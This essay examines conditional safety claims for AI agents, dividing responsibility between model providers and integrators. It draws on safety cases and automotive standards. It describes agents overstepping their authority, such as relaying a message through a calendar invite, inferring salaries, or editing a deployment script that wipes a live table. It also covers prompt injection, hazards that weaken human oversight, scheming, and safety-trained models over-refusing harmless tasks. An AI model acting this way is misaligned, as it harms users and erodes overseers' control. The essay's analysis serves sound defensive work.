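# Tool access, permissions and autonomy as conditions on safety claims for AI agents

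## What a conditional safety claim for an AI agent says

An AI agent is a model, usually a large language model, that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions such as editing files or paying invoices as well as write text. A conditional safety claim for an agent is a claim that it is safe enough if certain limits on its deployment hold, such as limits on its tools or on how long it runs without a break.

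Conditional safety claims arise because an agent is usually the work of two companies. The provider develops the model, tests it in some settings and makes it available to others. The integrator builds or runs an agent on that model and decides what the agent may do. The integrator makes most of these decisions after the provider has finished testing, and the provider may never learn of them. Any claim the provider makes about agents built on its model therefore depends on an assumption about what integrators will do, even if the provider doesn't state it.

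### How a model becomes an agent

By itself, a language model takes in text and returns text. The word "agent" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a function that takes an observation and returns an action, as Hugging Face explains in *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*. The environment then returns a new observation, and the loop repeats. To run in such a loop, a language model needs extra software called a harness. The harness passes context to the model, carries out the tool calls the model writes, feeds back the results and applies the permissions.

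*Trustworthy agents in practice*, an essay by Anthropic, the provider of the Claude models, describes a user asking an agent to file the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, and submits the expense through the company's system, which flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent has no record of the cap, so it asks the user whether it may fetch the expense policy from a shared drive, then continues. Unscripted steps like these make agents useful, but they also mean that no provider can list in advance every sequence of actions its model will produce.

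Anthropic divides an agent into four parts: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment it runs in. The provider trains the model, and the integrator chooses most of the rest. The integrator also supplies the credentials (the passwords and keys the agent uses to log in to other systems) and sets the approval steps, where the agent must wait for a person to accept an action. A provider that sells a finished agent is also its integrator. Anthropic has both roles in its own apps, where users can mark each action as always allowed, blocked or in need of approval.

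Many agents come from companies that did not train the underlying model, and public testing of the agents themselves is rare. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and found that nearly all ran on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini. It found safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 30. Someone choosing among the other 26 has little published safety testing to rely on beyond what the provider released about the underlying model.

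That evidence comes from particular set-ups. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating a harness and a model working together. If an integrator swaps the harness, the old score applies to a different combination from the one in use.

### Why a safety case always refers to a setting

Engineers in the nuclear and aviation industries faced this problem decades ago, and one of their answers was the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a standard definition from safety engineering, which requires the system to be safe "for a given application in a given operating environment".

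*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to the most capable general-purpose models. Its safety case has an objective, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for the arguments, and a scope, which is the conditions under which the case holds. In the paper's very general example, the objective is to avoid unacceptable risk, defined as a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The scope covers access through an online interface for anyone with a free account, with staff reviewing suspected violations. It also allows for one year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software other people build around the model, after which the developer must write a new case.

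A setting can be as broad as open-ended use by the public. Buhl and colleagues expect broad settings to get harder to defend as models become more capable, and suggest that developers may have to write safety cases for specific applications instead.

The setting largely determines how much harm a failure can cause. In a submission to the US standards agency NIST, Anthropic (2026) compares two agents that follow the same prompt injection, which is an instruction an attacker has hidden in content the agent reads. One agent runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, with a few narrow tools, while the other has broad access to files and a store of credentials. The model fails in the same way in both cases, but only the second failure is a serious incident. No single probability of harm for the model alone would therefore be right for both agents.

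### The claim and its logic

A limit on how someone deploys an agent, where a safety claim assumes that the limit holds, is a deployment condition. Call the conditions A1 to An, the harm H and the ceiling on its probability r. The claim is then:

*If A1 to An hold, the chance of harm H is at most r.*

In symbols, the claim is P(H | A1 ∧ … ∧ An) ≤ r. H has to be an event that people could recognise if it happened, such as the loss of customer records. The ceiling r needs a unit, such as per run or per year. The bound should hold for every deployment that meets the conditions, because a single integrator can learn very little about its own deployment from an average over all of them.

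If any condition fails, the agent is not necessarily dangerous, but the provider's argument no longer supports any conclusion about the chance of harm. An integrator that meets only five of six conditions therefore has no safety claim to rely on, unless the provider has separately shown one that requires only those five.

The overall limit on risk therefore depends heavily on the integrator. Let q be the chance that at least one condition fails in a given run. If nothing is known about such runs, the overall chance of harm can be as high as (1 − q) × r + q. If r is one in 10,000 and q is one in 100, this ceiling is about 1.01 per cent, roughly a hundred times r, and almost all of it is q. The true risk may be far lower, but further testing by the provider, however good, cannot bring the ceiling below one per cent.

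The provider shows that the harm stays below r if the conditions hold, and the integrator shows that they do hold. Computer scientists call this division of work assume-guarantee reasoning. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies it to agents' tool calls. A contract pairs assumptions A about the environment with guarantees G about the agent. The agent satisfies the contract if every behavior it can produce either satisfies G or violates A. In the paper's example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorization data, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit. If the service supplies bad data and the agent overpays, the agent has not broken the contract. The paper's monitor records failed assumptions separately from broken guarantees, which helps in assigning responsibility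 afterwards. In live use, it also blocks any action that would irreparably break either one.

Under this formalism, a provider could write assumptions so strict that no real deployment meets them, which would make its safety claim true but useless. Xiao and colleagues require that at least one environment could satisfy the assumptions. This requirement is easy to meet, so a provider that wants its claim to be useful also needs assumptions that integrators will accept in practice.

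Some researchers consider this all-or-nothing logic too brittle. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose contracts in which a small violation of an assumption weakens the guarantee by at most a proportional amount. This requires a measure of how far the real situation is from the assumed one, and they concede that nobody has such a measure for the semantic behaviour of language models. It is easy to imagine one for some conditions, such as a two-hour limit, where a run of two hours and ten minutes is slightly over. It is much less clear what a slight excess of credentials would be. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues add that if the provider replaces the model, the form of the contract survives but someone has to estimate all the probabilities again.

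An agent can also meet a condition according to the records but not in practice. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a paper on mathematically enforced limits for agents, gives the example of a payment that is recorded as within budget but may still have carried extra fees. The paper also asks who takes responsibility for a deployment's assumptions and what happens if they fail, questions that can't be answered within the logic.

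### Six kinds of condition

The limits that a provider might want to assume fall into six kinds, and each changes what can go wrong:

- Tools determine which kinds of action the agent can take at all, and every added tool is one more channel through which an attacker's text can reach the model.
- Permissions determine how far each tool reaches, so that a mistaken command does nothing under read-only access and destroys data under write access.
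- Approval steps let a person stop a harmful action before it takes effect, for as long as that person still reads the requests.
- Network access opens a way in for hostile instructions and a way out for private data.
- Memory that persists between sessions allows a planted instruction, or a plain mistake, to cause harm long after every check on the original input has finished.
- Run length adds occasions for error, and early errors feed into later steps.

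Anthropic's engineers calculate that an agent with a 75 per cent success rate on a task will succeed three times in a row only about 42 per cent of the time. This figure does not apply directly to the steps within one run, because those steps depend on each other, but long runs require the same kind of consistency.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator IMDA, separates an agent's action-space, which depends on its tools and the permissions on them, from its autonomy, which depends on its instructions and on how much people are involved. Limits on tools, permissions and network access mostly reduce the action-space, while approval steps and short runs mostly reduce autonomy, which some authors grade in levels. Memory fits neither category well, since it changes the information the model has when it chooses an action.

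A permission is what the harness, credentials and network technically let an agent do. Authorization is what the user or integrator has told the agent it may do, and it can be much narrower. "Authority" covers everything an agent has the power to do through either. An agent can stay within its permissions and still do something that nobody meant to allow. Anthropic's NIST submission describes two such agents. One has no email access but passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. The other is barred from the personnel system but works out salaries from budget documents and offer letters in shared storage.

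An integrator can check an agent's permissions in a configuration file but has no comparable way to check that the agent will stay within its authorization, because that depends on how the model behaves. If the conditions of a safety claim mention only permissions, the provider has to account for every unauthorized action that the permissions make possible, and r has to cover those actions.

### A coding agent with six limits

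Suppose an online shop uses an agent to fix bugs in its software. (The example and its numbers are invented.) The harm H is the permanent loss or leak of live customer data. The provider claims that H happens in at most one run in 10,000, under six conditions. "Production" means the live systems that customers use.

| | Kind | What the claim assumes | What the integrator has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
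| A1 | Tools | The agent's database tool connects only to a test database | The connection settings, and that the test database contains no real customer records |
| A2 | Permissions | The agent has no production credentials | That no file or setting within the agent's reach contains one |
| A3 | Approval steps | A person approves every deletion | That the harness blocks deletions until someone approves |
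| A4 | Network access | The agent cannot reach the open internet | The firewall rules |
| A5 | Memory | Nothing carries over from one session to the next | That each session starts from a clean workspace |
| A6 | Run length | Every run ends within two hours | A timer that the agent cannot change |

The provider has a lot of work to do too. To support the figure of one in 10,000 by testing alone, at 95 per cent confidence, it would need about 30,000 independent runs under A1 to A6 with no failure that it would count as H. The test runs would also have to resemble the shop's real ones.

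Suppose an engineer pastes a production password into the agent's session so that it can repair a live table. A2 then no longer holds. The agent may well do the repair perfectly, but none of those 30,000 runs is evidence that it will.

A loss can also occur while all six conditions hold. Suppose that on a different evening a developer asks the agent to fix one failing test. The agent fixes it and also edits a deployment script, which it has permission to change but was not asked to. The next morning the shop's release system runs the script with its own credentials and wipes a live table. The agent never held a production credential and never deleted anything itself, but the loss still counts against the provider's figure of one in 10,000. If the provider did not allow for such routes when it set the figure, it can raise r or add a seventh condition, that a person reviews every change to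 a deployment script. Each condition of that sort makes the claim easier for the provider to defend but gives the integrator more to comply with.

### Three positions

People who accept this logic can still disagree about which safety claims a provider can properly make. Some argue that a provider can claim safety under stated limits, and that an integrator who exceeds those limits must show that the resulting system is safe. Others argue that only the deployed system, with its actual tools and credentials, can be called safe, so the provider's claim is only evidence for someone else's safety case. Still others argue that a provider must cover the deployments it can reasonably foresee, including those in which integrators ignore the limits.

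## The case for claims that hold only under stated limits

One company may build a homework helper on a general-purpose model, while another has the same model rewrite the software that runs a warehouse. A provider that wants one safety claim to cover both has two bad options. The first is to choose a low figure, such as claiming in the online shop example that any agent on the model, however it is deployed, loses or leaks customer data in at most one run in 10,000. That claim would cover agents with full production credentials, no approval steps and an open internet connection, and it will probably be false for some of them. The second is to raise the figure until it is true of even the worst deployment anyone builds. If that figure is one run in five, the claim is useless to a shop whose agent only ever touches a test database.

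Supporters of conditional claims tie a safety figure to a described setting. Clymer and colleagues (2024), as quoted by Feakins and colleagues, include the setting in their definition of a safety case, and researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have since built safety case templates on their framework. Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario for a widely available general-purpose system one by one. They want each safety case to list the later changes it covers, the changes that call for a new case, and the uses it leaves out, such as medical diagnosis. A company building on the model can then see which risks it must address itself.

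### Each company vouches for what it controls

Neither the provider nor the integrator could write a complete safety claim alone. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022), a guide to IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, lists what an engineer must know before choosing a part for a safety system: how the part fails, what the rest of the system does, where it will run, and what inspection and maintenance are possible. The manufacturer typically knows only how the part fails. The integrator knows the rest but knows little about the part's design, so it relies on the manufacturer's information.

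Knowledge and control are split in much the same way for AI agents. The provider has the training records and test results, and usually only the provider can retrain the model. The integrator knows which passwords are stored in which folder and can revoke one in a minute. If the provider had to vouch for every integrator's firewall, it would have to either guess or forbid network access to everyone, including integrators who can manage it well. A conditional claim lets the provider leave the decision about network access to the integrator, who must then show that the firewall works.

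The model provider and the integrator share responsibility for some controls. Under the OPC Foundation's *Safety manual* rules for industrial devices, the vendor, the integrator or both are responsible for handling one timing parameter. Defences against prompt injection are similar, since the provider can train the model to resist hostile instructions and the integrator can limit what a fooled agent can do. A conditional claim that relies on shared controls has to state which company does what, or each may assume that the other has done it.

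### A part for a car that does not exist yet

Car manufacturers buy microcontrollers and general-purpose software from suppliers who have no idea which vehicle their product will end up in. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle adaptation of IEC 61508, calls such a product a safety element out of context. ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German electrical industry association, describes how the supplier and its customer divide the work:

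1. The supplier assumes the safety requirements that a future vehicle will place on the part. It also assigns a safety integrity level, which sets how rigorous the development and checking must be.
2. The supplier develops the part, verifies it against the assumed requirements and writes a safety case for it.
3. The supplier lists those requirements in a safety manual, together with its "assumptions of use", which are conditions that the customer has to fulfil.
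4. The customer works out the real safety requirements from the hazards of its own vehicle and compares them with the assumed ones. It also confirms that every assumption of use holds.
5. If something does not match, the customer has to add safety measures of its own or treat the part as unsuitable. If it departs from the manual's instructions, it has to justify that within its own project.

So the supplier writes the assumptions and the customer checks them. Chipmakers put this in their documentation. For example, Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* requires the system integrator to verify and fulfil all assumptions of use. The standard's own explanation of the approach is not binding, since it appears in ISO's *Road vehicles* (2012), a guideline that is informative only.

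Comparing the two lists can also reveal an assumption that nobody wrote down. In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues express a supplier's claims about a software component as assume-guarantee contracts. The component positions the lifting arm on two different construction machines. If an assumption fails, the customer can redesign the surrounding system, for instance by adding a converter between mismatched signals, or modify or replace the component. Two components may also have contracts with related timing guarantees, where one contract assumes particular compiler settings and the other omits them. Someone then has to re-evaluate the incomplete contract and add the missing assumption. The shop's provider had to do the same after the deployment script wiped a live table.

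The method takes work, and ZVEI warns that customers considering such a part easily overlook the effort of integrating it. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012), a paper on putting the approach into practice, describes difficulties in dividing the safety work among carmakers, their direct suppliers and chipmakers. Supply chains for agents can be just as long, with a cloud platform and a software vendor between the provider and the business that runs the agent.

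### The safety manual

IEC 61508 requires a manufacturer that claims compliance for a part to supply a safety manual and to back the manual's claims with evidence. The standard also calls for an independent assessment. The 61508 Association says this makes sense at the level of the part, because the assessor needs confidential design information that an integrator never sees. The integrator then checks the manual against its own application. Many manufacturers also offer a certificate, which the standard does not require and which does not replace the manual.

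Configurable products are the closest precedent for AI models. A factory safety controller can combine modules and wiring in many ways, and its manual must state which combinations reach which safety integrity level. The wrong combination may reach no level at all. The more flexible and complex the part, the more detail the manufacturer must provide. For software, the manufacturer must also write down the assumptions behind its design, since it cannot design for every possibility.

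Under IEC 61508, a safety integrity level applies to a whole safety function, such as a sensor, a controller and a valve that together stop a tank from overflowing, so even a perfect manual does not make a part's rating a rating of the finished system. The part's manufacturer can state only the highest level that the part could support. A model provider could likewise claim only that, with specified tools and permissions, the model is good enough for an agent that meets a given risk limit, provided the integrator does its share.

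### Operational design domains

In automated driving, the stated limits are called the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) gives the standard definition: the operating conditions for which a manufacturer specifically designs a driving system. Examples include restrictions on place, time of day and type of road. A robotaxi's domain might be the streets of one city, below a certain speed and when there is no snow.

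The manufacturer writes these limits, and in many countries a public authority checks the evidence behind them. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must demonstrate that their system poses no unreasonable risk and keep monitoring it on the road. They must also describe the domain's geography, roads, weather, lighting and traffic, according to the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft rules, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Authorities evaluate the tests and simulations and may demand more. National law determines how much checking happens before sale. European authorities test and approve a vehicle before it is sold, while manufacturers in the United States certify their own.

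The safety argument also covers what happens at the edge of the domain. According to the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, the manufacturer has to show that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or bringing itself to a condition of minimal risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) likewise sets separate performance requirements for driving at the domain's boundaries and for minimal-risk manoeuvres. If the manufacturer cannot show sufficient safety within its chosen conditions, York's guidance is to consider restricting them further.

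### What carries over to AI models

A model provider could do much the same by publishing a manual that lists the configurations it has tested and the risk figure for each, so that integrators could check their own set-up against the list. The manual could follow the structure described by Šljivo and colleagues, in which "strong" contracts have assumptions that must hold everywhere and "weak" contracts add guarantees for particular configurations. For example, a provider might always require that the agent cannot edit its own permissions, then promise one risk figure for agents without internet access and a higher risk figure for agents with it.

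The number of configurations is a serious obstacle. If each of the six kinds of condition had only three possible settings, there would be 729 combinations, and testing each one 30,000 times would take about 22 million runs. The provider could test only the loosest settings if tightening a limit never raised the risk, but every integrator would then get the figure for those settings. That assumption may not hold, because an agent without the obvious tool may find a stranger route to its goal. For example, one agent with no email access passed on a message in a calendar invitation.

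The possible failures of a car part are easier to list than those of an AI agent because the part's interfaces are fixed. ZVEI's guideline includes a worked example of software for a steering column lock, which must not engage while the car is moving. The analysts check each software component against prompts such as "too late", "too high" and "stuck-at". They find eight failure modes, three of them unsafe, and add a safety measure for each unsafe one. One unsafe failure is a speed reading of zero in a moving car, so the software may pass on a zero only after checking that the signal is intact. A brake controller can be analysed the same way because it receives and sends a known set of signals. Nobody could write such a list for a model with access to a command line, because it can output any command the computer will accept. Adding a tool enlarges the set of possible failures even if the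 model stays the same.

ZVEI assumes that software, unlike hardware, doesn't fail with a certain probability, and that a fault either violates a safety requirement or doesn't. But a language model may handle the same request well many times and then badly once, so its provider has to rely on tests that put a statistical bound on how often it fails.

Another difference is how unused abilities can be disabled. A safety element out of context often contains functions that a given car doesn't need, and ISO 26262 allows them if the customer can ensure that they stay deactivated. ZVEI suggests methods such as having the compiler remove unused code and checking that the application calls only the functions it needs. The integrator of a coding agent can block tools and inspect calls, but no compiler option removes a model's knowledge of how to break into a server. This is a good reason to base conditions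 on credentials and network connections, which an integrator can inspect, rather than on what the model will or won't attempt.

Automated driving is a weaker precedent than it looks, because the carmaker both states the limits and builds the vehicle that has to detect when it is outside them. A model provider is in that position only if it also runs the agent. Otherwise it sees the text that reaches its model but little of the firewall or the credential store. An integrator could program the harness to compare the agent's settings with the provider's conditions at the start of each run and refuse to continue if they differ, but the integrator could also switch that check off. Stopping is also harder to define for an agent. A car can often pull over, but an agent that halts halfway through moving customer records between two databases may leave both unusable. Conditions for agents should therefore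 cover how to stop a run as well as when.

A smaller problem is that the terms used to state limits can be vague. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium published a framework and lexicon so that manufacturers and transport authorities could describe design domains in the same terms (AVSC, 2020). For AI agents, a limit such as "no network access" is much vaguer. One integrator may take it to allow downloads from a public software library, while another may block every outside connection.

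### Assuming the danger away

A critic can reply that conditional claims are too easy to make. A provider could declare its model safe for handling email as long as no message contains hostile instructions. The claim may well be true, but the condition excludes the danger that worries a customer with an email agent. If an attack succeeds, the provider can say that the condition was not met.

The 61508 Association warns against certificates whose bold headline claims are "nullified by the small print". In its example, the manufacturer of a liquid-level sensor that depends on safety-related software asks the certifier to leave the software part of the standard out of the assessment. The association says the certifier should refuse to issue a certificate. Feakins and colleagues use the established term "paper safety" for safety cases that have become a bureaucratic exercise in approving what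 the developer already wanted to do.

The best reply is to restrict which conditions may count. A condition should be specific, achievable by an integrator, and met in typical deployments. "The integrator follows good security practice" is not specific, because two competent engineers could disagree about whether a given set-up complies. "No attacker ever writes to a web page that the agent reads" is specific, but no integrator can ensure it. A ban on all network access is specific and achievable, but typical deployments won't meet it if most customers buy the agent to do research online. Of the shop's conditions, the two-hour limit does well on all three requirements. The ban on production credentials is harder to judge, because it requires searching every file the agent can reach, and many teams leave passwords in unexpected places.

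Whether a claim covers typical use depends on how often all its conditions hold together. Suppose that each of six conditions holds in 90 per cent of deployments, and that they fail independently. All six then hold in only about 53 per cent, so a claim whose conditions each look reasonable leaves out nearly half of deployments. In practice, careful integrators probably meet most of the conditions and careless ones miss several, which would raise the share that meets all six. A provider can find out the actual share only by collecting evidence on how its customers deploy agents.

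Someone other than the provider should apply these tests. Buhl and colleagues ask reviewers to judge whether a safety case rests on reasonable assumptions, and add that the developer may need to explain how it will prevent uses outside the scope. They expect commercial interest to help, since a developer with a broader safety case can sell to more customers. This incentive seems weak unless customers or regulators read the conditions. Otherwise, a provider can sell to everyone while claiming safety only for the most cautious customers, so it has little reason to do the extra testing.

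The requirements can also conflict. A provider that follows York's advice and narrows its limits until it can demonstrate safety may end up with limits that hardly any customer meets. It should then state that it has no safety claim for ordinary deployments. An integrator that knows this can cut back the agent's access until the conditions hold, pay for its own testing, or decide against using the agent for that job.

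## The case that only the deployed system can be called safe

The shop's provider could add a seventh condition after the deployment script wiped a live table, but some safety researchers think a provider will always miss some routes like this one. They would apply the word "safe" only to the whole deployed system, which includes the model, the harness, the credentials, the other software within reach and the people in charge. On this view, a provider's test results are evidence that someone else can use to argue that a particular system is safe. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), which examines a research assistant made by NVIDIA, takes this view. It concludes that testing a model in isolation will often be insufficient, because weaknesses spread and grow as data flows between an agent's parts.

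### The BIG argument

Safety engineers at the University of York have worked this position out in most detail. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, propose a template for a safety case that covers a whole system. BIG stands for balanced (it weighs safety against other duties, such as privacy), integrated (it ties technical claims to claims about people and organisations) and grounded (it keeps to established safety engineering). The template contains four arguments, and the lower ones support the higher ones:

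1. The ethical argument claims that everyone affected gets a fair share of the benefits, the remaining risk and any limits on their autonomy.
2. The system argument claims that the deployed system is sufficiently safe throughout its working life, both inside its defined operating context and when it strays outside.
3. The argument for a purpose-specific model claims that the model meets the safety requirements that the system analysis has assigned to it.
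4. The argument for a general-purpose model claims that its capabilities don't cause unacceptable outcomes, either because it can't do the dangerous thing or because some control keeps the risk down.

A provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI would write the fourth argument. It can support a claim about a system but can't replace that claim.

An example from intensive care shows why proponents of this view insist on context. Researchers trained a model to recommend doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden large change in dose can harm the patient. The first version recommended such a change in 35 per cent of cases, while clinicians had made one in 3 per cent of the same cases. The researchers then added a penalty for large changes to the training, and the model's rate fell to 8 per cent. Choosing to measure changes in dose required knowledge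 of the treatment. Whether 8 per cent is good enough also depends on the ward, for instance on whether a doctor checks each recommendation.

The template has had little testing. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that engineers adopt safety cases because the idea looks sound, without robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. They also call for case studies on real AI systems.

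### Authority that the model does not see

A more radical argument holds that no amount of training could make a model safe to act. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, distinguish content harm from action harm. Content harm lies in the text a model outputs, such as defamation or instructions for a crime, so developers can reduce it by training the model to refuse. Action harm depends on whether the action was authorized. Deleting user 7731, for example, is harmless if an administrator asked for it but a serious incident if the request came from a stranger's document.

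On one definition, an agent's action is "aligned" only if it does what the user intended, stays within the authority the user granted, and does not carry out instructions planted by an attacker. An action *a* oversteps its authority if auth(*a*) ⊈ *A*, where auth(*a*) is the authority it exercises and *A* is the authority the user granted. The usual safety score measures only whether the model refused a malicious request and complied with a harmless one. Two agents that both finish a task therefore score the same, even if one used a tool limited to a single folder and the other used a tool with access to the whole account.

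Li and Zhao stake their position on two claims that evidence could overturn:

- Safety training can make a model less safe than it was before.
- Training on inputs and outputs cannot install action safety while intent and authority are missing from the input. The model can learn only surface features that tend to go with them.

If they are right, a separate program that knows *A* has to check every tool call before it runs.

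For the first claim they rely on *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), their earlier paper on small open models with seven or eight billion parameters. One Llama model refused 82.7 per cent of 289 attacks written to avoid obvious warning words. After training against prompt injection, it refused 37.4 per cent with one method and 26.7 per cent with another. The trained models also failed at the first step of about half to three-quarters of 97 harmless tasks, compared with about 3 per cent for the originals. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) offers an explanation. The attacks in the training data often share a narrow feature, such as their position in the prompt, and the model learns to reject anything with that feature.

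This establishes the first claim, which needs only one example of harmful safety training, but it doesn't show that such training usually backfires. One method raised a Mistral model's refusal rate for attacks from 12.8 to 18.0 per cent, and Meta's version of another left the completion of ordinary tasks almost unchanged. The experiments also provide little evidence about the far larger models behind most commercial agents.

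The evidence offered for the second claim does not fully support it. In *FORTIS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten frontier models a plain-language document stating what they were allowed to do, then asked them to pick tools for a job. The models failed in 45 to 67 per cent of cases, mostly by picking tools they should not have. The scoring is strict, since any tool outside the smallest sufficient set counts as excess. Still, the models exceeded limits that were stated in their input. This is a good reason to enforce limits outside the model, but it can't show that missing information caused the failures.

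A cleaner test is to supply the information and see what changes. Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SudoBench*, wrote 135 pairs of scenarios in which the same request is authorized in one half and unauthorized in the other. In one pair, a memo asks the agent to email a client's contact list to someone. The memo comes from a verified colleague in the first half and from an unverified outsider in the second. A model passes only if it gets both halves right. Across ten frontier models from early 2026, the results were:

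| What the model and harness were given | Pairs passed |
|---|---|
| No information about authority | 5.8% |
| The source of each document and a list of the user's permissions | 49% |
| The same, with a perfect block on unauthorized actions | 63% |

The input can include this information, and including it helps a great deal. But Siu and colleagues examined four related open-source harnesses and found that none passed the user's permissions to the model. Even with both kinds of information, the models carried out about 14 per cent of unauthorized requests and failed to complete well over a third of authorized ones. A harness can't fix the second failure by blocking calls, because it can only run the calls that a model makes.

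Training can also do more than the second claim suggests. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) proposes teaching models to reason about authorization before they answer. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model on 1,500 tasks with a penalty for using more authority than each task needed. On new tasks they designed, the share of runs in which the model succeeded but overstepped fell from 4.56 to 0.79 per cent. The improvement barely carried over to an outside benchmark from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), which checks whether agents reach for more powerful tools after a temporary failure. The rate of overstepping there fell only from 45.2 to 45.0 per cent, then to 38 per cent after a further 400 training tasks, half of them modelled on that benchmark. Tu and Tu recommend such training in addition to permission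 checks and sandboxes.

"Cannot be guaranteed by the weights" therefore fits the evidence better than "cannot be trained into the weights", which is too strong. The integrator knows what the user is permitted to do, but the model has that information only if the harness passes it on. Anyone reporting a figure for how well a model respects authority therefore has to state what information the harness gave the model.

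### Hazards in the company around the agent

Other hazards would remain even if the model respected every limit it knew about. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) looks for them in a typical AI company that uses a coding agent internally. One of its methods is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats an accident as a loss of control that can happen even if no part breaks. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, then diagram who gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back. For each command, they ask what happens if it is missing, wrong, mistimed or of the wrong duration, and what could cause each of these faults.

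The diagram for the coding agent has an oversight team, a software engineer, the agent and the company's code. Of the eight hazards they derived, these six would be hard to find by testing the model alone:

- The agent has more permissions than its task requires.
- The company adds the agent's code to its systems without an effective independent check.
- Automated filters alone decide which monitoring data reaches a person.
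- The agent works faster than its overseers can notice a problem and step in.
- The agent's own output influences the tests and monitoring tools used to judge it.
- Other systems depend on the agent in ways that prevent a safe shutdown.

In one scenario, the oversight team correctly decides to stop the agent, but the command arrives after the damage is done. Public documents from AI companies suggest that a flagged session reaches a human reviewer about 30 minutes after it ends. With that delay, a mistake in the first minute of the shop's two-hour run could go unseen by a person for two and a half hours.

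Carlucci and colleagues also used FRAM, a method for finding ways that ordinary variation in people's work can add up to a hazard. Over months, staff grant exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything and review more code in the same amount of time. Each change is reasonable, but the same pressure to get work done drives them all, so controls that were supposed to back each other up weaken together. A new model can create a similar gap overnight if the monitoring was tuned to the old one.

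Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed their company from public documents alone, did not confirm that any of the hazards occurs in practice, and expect that other analysts would produce a different list. A supporter of conditional claims could turn several hazards into conditions, and the shop's ban on production credentials already deals with part of the first hazard. Gradual weakening is harder to handle this way because the shop may meet a condition when it signs the contract and fail it later. It would have to keep collecting evidence for as long as the agent runs.

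### Integrators who cannot look inside

The company in that analysis built the model, which gives it an advantage that most integrators lack. A dental practice with a booking agent can't examine the training data or retrain the model, and probably employs nobody who could write a safety case. If 5,000 integrators each ran the 30,000 tests that the shop's figure requires, they would run 150 million tests in total, and much of that work would be repeated.

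Outside specialists can also have difficulty telling what a safety claim covers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concerns Google DeepMind's argument that a model is unable to scheme, meaning to pursue its own goals covertly. The published case did not specify whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. Integrators would face a similar problem with their own systems. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that traditional safety cases need clear system boundaries and known failure modes, which agentic AI lacks. A system's boundaries are hard to define if the agent can find and call new services while it works.

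Some dangers are also present in every deployment of a model. If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, it has that ability inside a homework helper and inside a warehouse agent, and neither integrator has much reason to test for it. Habli and colleagues accept this and compare such abilities to what engineers call a common cause failure, where one fault defeats many systems at once. They include the abilities to hide behaviour during tests and to undermine oversight. Thousands of separate safety cases could each show a small local risk and miss a flaw that would affect every deployment at once.

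They answer that developers should ensure, with high confidence, that models don't show these behaviours in any setting, but should not call the result "safe" until someone knows where the model will run. Harm from a pathogen also requires a person with the intent and resources to use the instructions, so the model doesn't cause it alone. The dispute is partly about words. A provider that sells access to the public has to assume that such a person may sign up, so it knows enough about the setting to assess that risk. Li and Zhao reach a similar position. They treat instructions for wrongdoing as content harm, and training a model to refuse as the right tool for preventing it. They leave open exactly which other properties belong in the model.

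The best reply is that an integrator can often limit what a model does without understanding it, just as a carmaker can use a chip it didn't design. If a person must review every change to a deployment script, the shop's table is much safer, whatever the reason for a bad edit. Such limits work when the model can cause harm only through a tool call. They help much less when a tutoring agent gives a distressed teenager dangerous advice, because the harm comes from the conversation itself and the integrator depends heavily on the provider's training.

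### What is left for the provider to claim

A provider that accepted this position could still claim quite a lot. It could say that the model lacks a dangerous ability, and list the tools and prompts its testers used to try to elicit it. It could report how the model behaves in a described harness, for example the share of unauthorized requests it refuses when it can see the user's permissions. It could also vouch for controls it runs itself, such as monitoring for misuse, and promise to warn integrators before it replaces a model.

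Only the shop could claim that its agent loses or leaks customer data in at most one run in 10,000. It would have to cite the provider's 30,000 test runs and argue that its own bugs, database and release process are similar enough to the tested ones. Under the conditional approach, the shop could use the figure as soon as it met the six conditions. The extra argument takes time and money, but to make it the shop would have to trace what happens to the agent's edits overnight, and would have a good chance of finding the deployment script before it ran.

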